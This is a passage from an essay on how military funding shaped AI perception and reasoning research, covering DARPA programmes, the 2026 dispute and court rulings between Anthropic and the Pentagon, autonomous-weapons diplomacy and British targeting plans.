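| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (best entry in the 2020 contest) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | – |

OpenAI got its 87.5% by spending far more on computing than the contest allowed, and scored 75.7% within the limit. The third version replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Its first scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because scores on the second version rose from under 5% to nearly 85% in eleven months.

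Google employed Chollet when he wrote the first version of ARC. A non-profit foundation that he set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop now runs the tests. ARC is an exam, so it could not become a military system. It is still relevant to armed forces because the companies that passed it, including OpenAI and Google, have sold the same general models to the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon asked researchers for

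The armed forces wanted machines that could reason long before they could buy them, and they said so in their calls for research proposals. Widder and colleagues collected 46,175 calls from the American government's public grants website, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then narrowed these to the 7,187 that were PDF files. They put these in a searchable database, grouped the calls that recurred year after year under nearly the same title, and used a statistical program to sort the calls' language into 40 topics. They then closely read the calls that these tools had found.

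They found that calls for basic research often had military aims. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, named after the engineer behind *Science, the Endless Frontier*, invited "blue sky" research, but its objectives also included new military capabilities and training students for the defence workforce. An Army call to historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help artillery find targets. Another call, labelled basic research, was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

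This finding follows partly from the Pentagon's definition of basic research, which already ties it to long-term national security. Widder and colleagues make the stronger claim that, to win funding, applicants learn to think about problems as the Defense Department does, and that the word "basic" lets them avoid the moral question. One of their examples is Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the department. Its computer science school separates weapons research from other military research, and it counted a tactical vehicle named Crusher as other military research because the university had not built any weapons onto it.

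The grant documents cannot prove the claim about researchers, however. A call describes what officials hope to fund, but not who applied, who won, or whether anyone changed their work to fit it. Showing that would take the researchers' own proposals, which Glantz and Albers had in their study of Stanford. Widder and colleagues present their examples as indicative, not as a survey, so their study does not measure what share of basic research calls mention weapons. It also leaves out 2,105 Defense Department documents in other formats, though they found these were mostly forms or duplicates.

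Widder and colleagues also traced how the Pentagon's funding calls changed over time. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind AlexNet and YOLO, and in several it barred applicants from using the method. After about 2020, it treated AI as inevitable while still listing the same weaknesses. New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became fashionable among academics. This evidence suggests that the Pentagon was following the field at least as much as leading it, and Widder and colleagues therefore call the relationship "mutual enlistment".

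### DARPA's reasoning programmes

DARPA's Mind's Eye programme, which opened in 2010, aimed to build a camera that could recognise actions as well as objects, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. The system was to learn each action from a few labelled examples and recognise it in new scenes, which is roughly the ability tested by Bongard's puzzles and ARC. It also had to infer what it could not see, for example that an object was still inside a building if a person had carried it in and come out without it. In 2022 DARPA returned to the problem with Environment-driven Conceptual Learning (ECOLE), in which a person and a machine build up new concepts together while they analyse images and video.

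Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, also announced in 2022, combines neural networks with explicit logic, so that engineers can check how a system reached its conclusion. DARPA planned to demonstrate it by adding reasoning to target recognition in a reconnaissance mission in a crowded city, where an autonomous vehicle has to work out which people and vehicles are friendly, hostile or neutral.

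Other programmes have much less direct military uses. AI Quantified (2024) seeks mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will work and when it will fail. Exponentiating Mathematics (2025) aims to build an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians that can break a hard problem into smaller useful results and prove them. The mathematics programme would probably have failed the Mansfield Amendment's original test, but it easily passes the looser one that replaced it, because almost every military function could benefit from better reasoning.

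### One model, many tasks

Each recogniser in this history needed its own labelled images, training and tests before the military could use it. Because that work was visibly military, people could refuse to do it.

A general model needs much less task-specific development. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and often images, to continue whatever it is given. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can summarise a contract or an intercepted message, depending on the documents and the request. An intelligence officer can describe a new task in a sentence and have a first result within a minute, without a separate target programme beforehand.

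The military did need access and fewer refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude entered government service. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial version, which in 2025 had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners responded by adjusting what the agency could use. Claude already had the ability, so adapting it consisted largely of deciding what to permit.

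A language model running in a data centre does not replace the small detector on a drone that has lost its radio link, and general models make their own kinds of mistakes, including confident false statements. But for the office work around targeting (reading, sorting, comparing and drafting), civilian products and military tools had become nearly the same.

### How the companies changed their rules

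Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. Armed forces could therefore be customers if they did not use the models for weapons, a distinction Google had also made in 2018. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the drone maker Anduril on defending against enemy drones.

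In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Four competing laboratories were now working for the Pentagon, about 18 months after OpenAI changed its policy. The sums were small for companies of this size, but the Pentagon only had to pay to adapt models that already existed.

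Anthropic's terms for defence customers were already looser than those for the public. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

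### What the models do in military systems

The best-documented use is in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was part of the platform during the campaign against Iran. It drew on large amounts of classified data to provide targeting and help prioritize targets. Media reports also linked Claude to the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026.

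Scientific American described Claude's role more modestly, saying that it summarised information and could not fire weapons. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a summary can rank sites by importance without firing at them. Either use appears to have been within Anthropic's limits, which restricted weapons that act without a person but not targeting support. None of these accounts gives an error rate, and it is not obvious how to define one for a summary. A detector's identification of a truck can be marked right or wrong, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important report.

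Most military users have more routine tasks. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work, is mainly for drafting, research and analysis. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described ordering staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the difference is little evidence of which model is better.

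### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

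Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February.

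The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. American forces attacked Iran the following morning, with Claude still running in Maven. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

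### The case on each side

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit, summarized the disagreement in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Anthropic says Claude is not ready for safe use in these two ways, while the department says that it, not a private company, must decide what is safe for its AI tools to do.

The Pentagon's argument is partly practical. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026), a senior official said that the edges of both categories were unclear and that the department could not negotiate one use at a time. The drones in Ukraine support the point about unclear edges, since software that steers a drone into a truck after a pilot has picked out the truck might or might not count as a fully autonomous weapon. No commander would want to depend on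 phoning a company for permission, but Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to do that whenever it needed an exception.

Another argument is about who should govern, since the armed forces answer to elected officials and the law, while a company answers to its owners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer objects when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

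Anthropic's first argument was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given the consequences of a mistake. It said it knew this from training and testing the model. Nobody in the litigation appears to have disproved the claim, but the argument weakens as models improve.

Anthropic's argument on surveillance applies even to a model that works perfectly. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can already collect a great deal about people, from their social media posts to their permits to carry a gun. The law was written when no one could read all of that information. A capable model could combine these records into a profile of every citizen without any single step being illegal, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it. The law also leaves a gap on weapons. No American statute bans autonomous weapons,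 and the main restriction is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. A limit in a supplier's contract was worth having because the department could not change it alone.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not the company, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. The lawsuits were about whether it could also label the company a danger to national security.

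### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | These, and also manipulating a product, even with good motives |
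| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, two votes to one |

Lin found that the government's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, Michael warned of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a battle. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once it was on military systems. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close". She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

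The appeals court in Washington focused on future versions of Claude rather than the one already installed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the ruling at length. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could restrict what Claude does, because the military cannot keep using an old version for ever and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new one through training. It also held that the company's good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law. On free speech, the judges held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

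The majority was right that a model can refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, whatever the contract permits. The health agency had encountered such refusals. But every AI company trains its models, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed only in having stated its limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson argued similarly in dissent that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that is honest about its restrictions, and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten the next supplier with the same label.

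According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The OpenAI and Google employees were defending a competitor's policy, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had tried to change their own company's.

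### The position in December 2026

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Claude, that the Maven system had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude. Michael said that Maven users liked ChatGPT much better and found Grok faster, but he is not a neutral judge, having led the department's side of the dispute. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. With several suppliers connected, the department will find it easier to replace the next company that objects.

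Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the $200 million ceiling on its contract. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing mainly that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. While the appeals court's ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their non-military business.

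## What the cases share, and whether the research could have been steered

The table compares the nine cases, from the perceptron to general reasoning. The time runs from the start of the work to the first military test or use. A system could enter service much later, or not at all.

| Case | Who paid | Researchers' aim | Route to the military | Time taken | Attempt to steer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
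| Perceptron | US Navy, with some civilian money | A model of the brain | Navy contract in the same laboratory | 4 years | None | Tests on silhouettes, no system in service |
| Photo-screening machines | CIA, Army, Air Force | Sorting film for interpreters | Direct contracts | Military from the start | None | Too many false alarms |
| University research, 1967–1973 | Defense Department | Mostly the professors' own questions | Military laboratories helped select proposals | Not applicable | Protests, Mansfield Amendment | Defence laboratories left the universities and kept working |
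| DARPA's vision programmes | DARPA | General methods for interpreting scenes | University teams paired with companies | 1 year | Published critique of Strategic Computing | No project stopped |
| Infrared and radar recognition | Army, Air Force, DARPA, later foreign governments | Recognising vehicles | Direct contracts, then free data | Military from the start | None | High scores on public tests, poor ones in new scenes |
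| Convolutional networks | Mostly civilian employers and agencies | Modelling the brain, reading handwriting | Published methods | 37 years from the neocognitron, 5 from AlexNet | Japanese declarations, Hinton's move to Canada | Better recognisers for everyone, armed forces included |
| Project Maven | Pentagon | Putting commercial methods to use | Contracts with companies | Under 1 year | Google employees' protest, company pledge | Google left and others took over |
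| YOLO | US Navy, National Science Foundation, a private award | Fast detection for cars and robots | Free code | About 10 years | Redmon's withdrawal, restrictive licences | New versions without him, adopted on both sides in Ukraine |
| General reasoning | Mostly civilian agencies and companies | Understanding thought, selling assistants | Contracts for existing models | 1 to 2 years | Anthropic's contract limits | The Pentagon changed suppliers |

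The researchers' aims were a poor guide to how their work was used. Frank Rosenblatt wanted a theory of the brain and Yann LeCun's employers wanted to read cheques, yet engineers could use both methods to look for ships or tanks. The central ideas were public in nearly every case. The military parts, such as the list of targets and the labelled images, came later and needed far less original thought.

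Poor performance delayed military use much more than opposition did. Technical trouble held back both the CIA's photo-screening machines, which nobody opposed, and DARPA's self-driving vehicle, which met organised criticism. Once recognition systems worked well enough, the protest at Google delayed Project Maven by some months at most.

The cases differ most in who could refuse. In 1961 a few officials and one laboratory could have kept the perceptron away from aerial photographs, at least for a while. In 2018 thousands of Google employees could object, but several other companies could do the work. Anyone could download YOLO's code, so nobody could withhold it.

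### Did military money change the direction of research?

Even if nobody could have kept the results from the armed forces, military funding may have changed what researchers studied. Historians have debated this mainly in relation to physics. In a 1987 study of quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and then the laser, Paul Forman argued that physicists' questions had shifted towards techniques and devices the military wanted. The physicists believed they were using military money to pursue their own questions, but Forman thought they had lost control of their field's direction.

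Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that nobody can say physics was diverted without knowing what course it would otherwise have taken, and that there was no purer physics for it to be diverted from. In his view, physicists did what the conditions of their time allowed, and defence money also widened the range of fundamental research.

The two positions are partly compatible. Forman may well be right that physicists would have chosen different problems if their money had come from elsewhere, but those problems need not have been purer. The remaining disagreement is over whether the change was a loss, which depends on what one thinks physics is for.

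Unlike physics, perception research can be compared across sponsors, because civilian sponsors paid for similar work at the same time. Azriel Rosenfeld found that character recognition, medical microscopy and the analysis of aerial photographs all needed much the same processing steps. This counts against a strong version of Forman's argument, in which military money produces a different kind of science. It leaves room for a weaker version, since the Pentagon's funding led professors to study infrared pictures of trucks and determined which graduates learned how to do it.

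It may also have changed researchers' habits. Widder and colleagues cite research on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. That research found that the field's culture changed when the Pentagon moved from long-term funding to competition on standard tests. Something similar seems to have happened in radar target recognition, where researchers reused the same radar images of ten vehicles for twenty years.

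The historian Yarden Katz takes a harder line than Forman, and applies it to AI as a whole. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, summarises Katz's view that AI's changes of technique distract from its unbroken service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. Haigh also describes Paul Edwards's argument that ARPA drew AI into an attempt to shield the United States with high technology. Haigh replies that AI was not special, since military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s and spent little of it on AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out AI, but it doesn't answer Forman, because he was criticising a whole discipline.

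Haigh's account contains better evidence against Katz. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, whose laboratory leaders favoured programs that manipulate symbols by rules of logic. Research on neural networks, which eventually made target recognition work, continued through its lean years partly on Canadian civilian money. If ARPA diverted AI research, it diverted it away from the method that later suited the armed forces best. Marvin Minsky claimed that defence money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

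James Dobson, who co-wrote the study of Rosenblatt's life, makes a narrower argument about images in *The Birth of Computer Vision* (2023). He traces the field's methods to Cold War reconnaissance and argues that assumptions from that period survive in them. The Buffalo experiments fit this argument well. It is harder to see what ImageNet, with its pictures of dogs and mushrooms, owes to reconnaissance beyond the task of sorting images into fixed classes, which the post office also needed to do.

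The same worry has returned at the University of Michigan, which is planning a computing facility with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, predicts that the partnership will draw researchers and students towards questions relevant to nuclear weapons, and draw scientific computing away from other subjects. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers match their questions to the available funding without being ordered to, as they did at Stanford in 1971.

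### Changing who pays

If sponsors influence the choice of problem, replacing a military sponsor with a civilian one probably changes the research. But different research can still produce an equally usable recogniser, as it did with convolutional networks.

The American Physical Society, a supporter of defence research, has credited laser-guided weapons, stealth materials and night vision to the Pentagon's long commitment to basic and applied research. If only the results mattered, a civilian agency could have paid for the same physics and the armed forces would still have had their weapons. But John Foster argued in 1969 that the Pentagon also needed contact with scientists. The drop in new PhDs joining defence companies that Gross and colleagues measured after the cuts of the 1970s supports his argument.

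Changing the sponsor can therefore slow military technology by interrupting the supply of trained people, though the published ideas remain available. In the 1970s it also left fewer scientists for civilian work. A government that replaced all the lost military funding with civilian money could avoid some of that damage, but it would also be training people whom defence companies could hire.

There is also little money to move. According to Widder and colleagues, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, so it made up less than 2.5% of the total.

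### Refusing the money

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, worked on cognitive maps, the mental representations people use to find their way around. During a postdoctoral year funded by DARPA, he learned that military agencies were the most interested in his work. They wanted it for intelligent cruise missiles, according to the biographical article *Benjamin Kuipers*, and he decided that he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

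Kuipers told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that there is certainly "virtuous research funded by military agencies". He refuses that work too, because he regards his refusal as "a testimony", which "has to be clear and visible to be useful".

This makes it hard to refute his position by pointing out that engineers guided cruise missiles without him. He was trying to persuade other scientists, and he seems to have had only modest success, since the Pentagon still provides a large share of the funding for university computer science. He did show that refusing such money need not end a career, as he went on to chair the computer science department at the University of Texas and become a fellow of the main American association for AI.

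The most interesting reply comes from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who shared his instincts but in 2008 accepted an invitation to apply for Air Force money to study how cultures vary. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) gives two reasons. The money would improve computer simulations in the social sciences, and American planners who understood cultural differences better might have avoided mistakes that killed many Afghans and Iraqis.

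A colleague asked Bryson how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she already published all her code openly and didn't know who used it, so she might be affecting that already. The colleague said angrily that this was why she studied the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or bad. Bryson was about to draw on her own research on the evolution of language in her Air Force proposal.

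The story is a good argument against the belief that choosing a harmless subject frees a researcher from responsibility for harm, but a weaker argument for taking any particular grant. Bryson had earlier taken a job in England largely because, by her account, the United States was funding only battlefield robotics in her area, and she did not think that taking people out of warfare made the world safer. She also accepts that military money influences which disciplines grow. She and Kuipers both set limits on military involvement, but they disagree about where those limits should be.

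Some calls for proposals make the decision easy because they state the military use. Widder and colleagues quote one from the Air Force's munitions laboratory for research on recognising targets and passing them automatically from sensors to weapons. Mathematicians have a harder choice, because the use may be decades away. William Thurston wrote *Military Funding in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1987) at the request of colleagues who were worried that such funding was growing. In *The Lie of "It's Just Math"*, Leinster (2020) passed on an appeal from Jade Master, a mathematician in California, who urged colleagues "to stop letting the military benefit from our work". Refusing grants would not achieve that, since any army can read a published theorem. Mathematicians would have to stop publishing, or persuade governments to change what they do with the results.

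### Would others have found the same methods anyway?

People who take military money often say that somebody else would have done the work, and much of the history supports them. Bernard Widrow built learning machines at about the same time as Rosenblatt. Paul Werbos described a way of training networks with several layers in his 1974 thesis, and LeCun and David Parker each arrived at a version in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the paper that made it famous.

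How much one refusal matters depends on how many others are working on the problem. Suppose that *n* equally good groups work independently, that each would need *T* years on average if it were alone, and that a group's chance of success stays the same from year to year. The first success then takes *T*/*n* years on average. If one group quits, the average delay is

*T*/(*n* − 1) − *T*/*n* = *T* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

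If *T* is 20 years and ten groups are working on a problem, one departure delays the result by less than three months. The delay is 20 months with four groups and ten years with two. When Joseph Redmon stopped working on YOLO, far more than ten groups were working on object detection.

Real research groups are not independent, because they read each other's papers. A group that stops publishing deprives the others of its ideas, so the formula may understate the delay. But a scientist who leaves one group often joins another, which shortens the delay. Multiple discovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most of these inventors had read the same earlier work and some had funding from the same agencies.

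The argument works better for one person than for everyone together. The Pentagon's retreat from the universities in the 1970s resembled many groups quitting at once, and it had an effect. The argument also barely applies to the specifically military parts of the work. A civilian company has little reason to fly a radar past Soviet tanks, so an armed force has to pay for that itself. It can use its own employees, who have already decided they are willing to do it.

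### Separate laboratories, pledges and licences

Universities, companies and programmers have each tried to steer research through the laboratories, staff or code they controlled, but they had no power over the alternatives to them.

Cornell, MIT and Stanford gave up their defence laboratories, but the laboratories kept operating. In 1972, new rules at the University of Michigan banned some projects. A separate institute took over most of them and became a leader in sensors for missiles that can tell one target from another. These changes distanced campuses from secret work, but even that may not last. The Nation reports that the armed services, which need experts in AI and robotics, want to work alongside academics on campus again.

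Google's 2018 pledge was weak because Google could cancel it, and it did. A licence that forbids use in weapons is better because it binds other people, but a developer can seldom find out that an army has broken it. Anthropic's contract limits were stronger than either because they bound the customer and could not be changed without Anthropic's consent, but the customer then bought from someone else. A restriction like this can hold only if the alternatives are worse or their suppliers insist on the same terms.

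### Rules on how weapons are used

Governments can regulate every supplier, but most of their rules don't cover research. The American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and developers must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions.

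The directive places few limits on aided recognition. Software may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets without the senior review that autonomous weapons need, as long as an operator selects the targets. A drone that steers itself into a truck after its pilot has chosen the truck would normally be exempt, as would a system that recommends a thousand sites a day to people who approve them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need.

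International rules would be harder to change than a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that work by consensus. The treaty's one encouraging precedent is the parties' 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban didn't restrict research on lasers, and armies still use them to guide bombs. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, and autonomous drones are much more attractive to countries at war.

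The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Many governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold favours a protocol. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a version that proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to this wording, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

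Under the final text, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

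Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but fewer than Stop Killer Robots' headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests. According to JURIST, the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating one. The number matters little anyway, because decisions require consensus and Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind either country.

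Even the treaty they wanted would probably leave out much of what happened in Iran, because people approved the strikes there, according to published accounts. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke in Geneva about AI "in the targeting cycle" as well, but most of the negotiation concerned the weapon itself.

### Britain's targeting plans

Britain is an example of how quickly a national rule can come under pressure. Its main project is the Digital Targeting Web, a set of systems that will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. In an example from a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology briefing, a radar detects a suspected tank, and the system tells a commander that a drone is close enough to check. If the drone confirms the tank, the system proposes the best weapon nearby. The government has promised £1 billion for the web, with the first elements due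 in 2026 and a working version in 2027. In November, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a report from the London defence research institute RUSI, judged the foundations strong but found gaps in carrying out the plan.

In that example the drone gives the commander a second look, the kind of check that might have saved the school in Minab. But the promised gain is speed, and a second look takes time. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes a related Army programme, Asgard, for which the Ministry of Defence chose 26 companies in January 2026. Critics in the article argue that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians, which is too strong because staff could spend the time they save on checking. Whether they do depends on their orders, not on the software.

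British policy promises "meaningful human control", and the country says it uses no fully autonomous lethal weapons. That assurance has rested partly on how Britain defined autonomy. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, the political scientist Christian Enemark told a parliamentary committee that Britain had counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". He pointed out that this seems to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI, so the drones that now choose targets in Ukraine might not count as autonomous.

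In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post that quotes the story, reports that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said "there must be a human in the loop" but allowed for exceptional cases. The government published its Defence Investment Plan on 30 June, and MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) says that under the plan some future weapons will attack without a person authorising each strike. An aviation company's blog is weak evidence for such a large change, but it is consistent with the Financial Times report.

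The safeguards have been changing too. The campaign group Drone Wars reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry replaced its AI ethics panel with an expert group and exempted a £100 million AI taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has since stepped up its ambitions.

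The allies' standards use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, cites Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states ask for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how long a reviewer must look at a target or what the reviewer must consult besides the screen.

### Which lessons apply to research on reasoning

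The lesson about sponsors applies most directly, because the general models were already built with civilian money. Moving more reasoning research from DARPA to a civilian agency would do little to change what the Pentagon can buy. It might still affect young researchers, whose first grants and contacts influence where they work later.

A refusal could have more effect than it did with detectors. Anyone could copy YOLO, but a few companies control the strongest models, so a company can decline a contract or train a model to refuse a task. In the formula above, these companies are closer to the case of four groups than of ten. The four competitors with Pentagon contracts in 2025 could together have imposed a limit that no one company could impose alone. They did not, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. Concentration also makes it easier for a government to apply pressure, because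 it can threaten one company with the Defense Production Act but could not have threatened everyone who had downloaded YOLO.

The companies' control has limits even without that pressure. Anthropic's influence over a version of Claude ended once it had delivered that version to the military. Companies have also published some language models for anyone to download, including Meta's Llama, which Russian developers have adapted. Like the detectors, these models cannot be withdrawn. How far the comparison fails therefore depends on the task. An armed force may badly want the strongest model for planning a complicated operation, so the model's owner can bargain. But a weaker model that nobody can withdraw may be good enough for sorting and summarising reports.

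Research on abstraction, such as work on the puzzles of Bongard and Chollet, is a poor place to intervene. The field is small and public, and it would contribute to weapons only through a general model that companies would build anyway. However, tests direct researchers' effort, as the Pentagon's did in language research and as ARC has done at companies such as OpenAI and Google. People who design such tests may influence the direction of reasoning research more than a grant officer does, though a better test would not reveal who uses the result.

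Rules on use transfer best in principle, since they apply whatever the research was for, but they are harder to write for a model that reasons than for one that recognises. An inspector can count how many tanks a detector missed, but to judge a recommended target, the inspector needs to know which records the model read, what it left out and what the reviewer checked. A general model on a central server could at least keep a log of each request and answer, whereas a detector on a drone usually cannot send such a log back. Legislators could require these logs, and access to them for someone outside the chain of command, without restricting any research.
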